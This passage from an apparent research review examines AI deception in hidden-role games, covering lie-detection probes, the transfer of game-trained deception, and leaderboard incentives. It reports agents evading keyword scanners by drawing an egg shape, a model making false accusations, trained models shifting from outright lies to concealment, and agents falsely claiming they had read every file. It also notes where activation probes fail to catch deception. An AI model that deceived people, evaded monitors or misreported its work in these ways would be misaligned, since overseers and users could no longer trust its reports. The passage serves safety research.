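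The AI Village game was too small to rank the agents. Only Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 planted an egg undetected, both on their second try, after they had seen other saboteurs fail. Opus 4.6 noticed that the other agents' scanners searched only for words, so it drew an egg-like shape. Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.2 never rolled the 1 that would have made them saboteurs, so nothing is known about how they would have done in that role.

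In the same game, DeepSeek-V3.2 became convinced that GPT-5 was a saboteur and claimed to find the word "EGG" in the blank spaces of one of its scripts. The others voted unanimously to remove GPT-5, which had never been a saboteur.

### The Among Us sandbox

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found that models trained with reinforcement learning deceive better than they detect deception. They based this on separate Elo ratings for impostors and crewmates from 2,054 games in 2025. Each game had two impostors and five crewmates, and the prompts gave only the rules and suggested no lies. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stood out as impostors, but their crewmate ratings were about the same as those of smaller models. The researchers took this as a sign that AI progress was improving deception more than detection.

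The game's structure may explain much of the difference. Each game randomly assigned models to a team of five crewmates and a team of two impostors, so one model's skill at detection would affect the result less than its skill at deception. The detection ratings would then be close together even if the models differed greatly. Crewmates can also win by finishing their tasks without catching anyone. In *Lies We Can See*, where one model played the whole crew, models that won more as impostors also won more as crewmates, with a correlation of 0.71 across 12 models. That study used newer models and a 3D version of the game, so the comparison isn't exact, but it gives no sign that models have improved in only one role.

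The second part of the study tested whether lies can be detected from a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on activations from the middle layer of Phi-4, a Microsoft model. They used contrasting honest and dishonest examples from outside the game, then tested the probes on Among Us. Each result below is an AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen deceptive example a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

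| Text given to Phi-4 | All actions | Speeches only |
|---|---|---|
| The action or speech alone | 0.653 | 0.984 |
| With the player's private reasoning | 0.948 | 1.000 |
| With the game's messages to the player as well | 0.938 | 0.967 |
| With the system prompt as well | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The perfect scores in the last row are the least informative, since a probe may just be responding to the word "impostor", a possibility Golechha and Garriga-Alonso raise. The 0.984 for speeches alone is more impressive, but the label was almost the same as the player's role, so the probe may have learned how impostors talk instead of which statements were lies. Phi-4 was given only the speech, so the clues must have been in the words, and a text classifier might do as well. On the full set of actions, most of which involve no speech, the probe did only a little better than guessing unless it also had the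 player's reasoning. It would therefore miss much of the silent camouflage that worked so well in *Lies We Can See*.

Probes trained on the game also detected deception in other datasets, but they failed on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions with true and false answers. The successful results don't show whether a probe would catch a model that lies for its own reasons, because much of the data comes from models that were playing a part or were told to be dishonest. Smith and colleagues warn that a detector that works on such examples may fail on deception that a model has planned itself.

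### Does the skill transfer?

The November 2026 training study *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* is the most direct test of transfer. Qwen3-4B played against Gemma 3 27B in the three games it had trained on (Werewolf, Undercover and Insider) and in three others (Spyfall, The Resistance and The Chameleon).

| Stage | Wins in the trained games | Wins in the other games |
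|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33% | 39% |
| After imitation | 57% | 40% |
| After 180 steps of practice | 81% | 54% |
| After 240 steps of practice | 86% | 45% |

Imitation helped only in the games the model had seen. Practice also helped in games it hadn't seen, but the 54% overstates the gain because the researchers chose the stage of training that did best on those games. A repeat of the same training had fallen to 38% by step 180, and ten runs that used less compute averaged 46% at the end. A gain of about seven points is a safer estimate than 15. All six games have hidden roles, and training did not significantly improve results in the bluffing games the researchers also tried.

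Only the majority side's gains held up against an unfamiliar opponent. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (October 2026) also found that skill on the majority side carried over. Its trained model won between 72% and 96% of those games against a range of opponents, including some it had not met in training. Skill at detecting lies may transfer better than skill at lying, perhaps because a lie has to suit a particular listener.

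The November study also tested Qwen3-4B outside games, using AI-LieDar, a set of dialogues in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news. In one dialogue, the assistant knows a product has a faulty zipper.

| Stage | Truthful | Partly deceptive | Outright false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
| After imitation | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
| After 180 steps of practice | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
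| After 240 steps of practice | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

After practising the games, the model told fewer outright lies elsewhere, but it replaced them with concealment and evasion, and the share of truthful answers did not rise. Its play had changed in a similar way. Hidden players told fewer checkable falsehoods and more often accused someone they knew to be innocent, which can't be disproved from the game record. The model's way of deceiving therefore carried over from the games, although its success at hiding did not. This is the best evidence that training on these games can affect behaviour elsewhere, but it comes from one small model, and another AI model both played the human and judged the answers.

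It also doesn't cover models that have never trained on such games. For them, the main question is whether a high rating as a werewolf predicts deception in ordinary work. Casey and colleagues cite a study that offers a realistic setting for a test. Agents had to review a set of files, and most runs skipped some of them. In most of those runs, the agent claimed to have read everything or hid the gap. A tester could give that job to a dozen models with known ratings as hidden players and see whether the ratings predict which models make the false claim and which make it convincingly. Repeating the test with people reading the reports would show whether skill at fooling other models works on humans.

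### Do leaderboards reward better deceivers?

Olson and colleagues worry that benchmarks for deception could help train more capable deceivers, so they chose not to build a training framework for LieCraft. *Lies We Can See* was similarly cautious and trained only a crewmate model, to make it better at catching impostors.

Kelly calls Werewolf a "secure environment" for safety research, where testers can probe a model's ability to deceive without real-world stakes. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso think even training models to deceive in their sandbox is relatively low-risk. They argue that such models would be no better at economically valuable work and that their deception would stay in the sandbox.

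The AI-LieDar results count against the second half of that argument, since training on games changed how Qwen3-4B misled people in dialogues unrelated to games. The first half is also doubtful, because Kelly's announcement also presents Werewolf as a test of the communication and negotiation skills that AI assistants need. If companies believe that, they have a commercial reason to train for a higher score, and part of the score comes from playing the werewolf.

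Even so, games have already been useful for trying out defences against deception. Casey and colleagues used Four Bridges to compare two methods on Qwen3.6-27B, which deceived the other agents in 86% of runs. Pushing the model's activations in a direction associated with honesty reduced this to zero at the strongest setting, while training the model to stay honest under adversarial pressure reduced it to 6%. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) used deception games run with the Among Us software as part of the training data for a new lie detector.

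Researchers don't need to train models to be better werewolves, because existing models already lie well enough to test defences against. The gains that carried over best outside the games came from training models in the ordinary roles. Leaderboard organisers could therefore rank models only by how well they play those roles, and publish the hidden-role results separately as a measure of risk. Companies would then have less reason to train models to deceive, and researchers would still have the hidden-role data.
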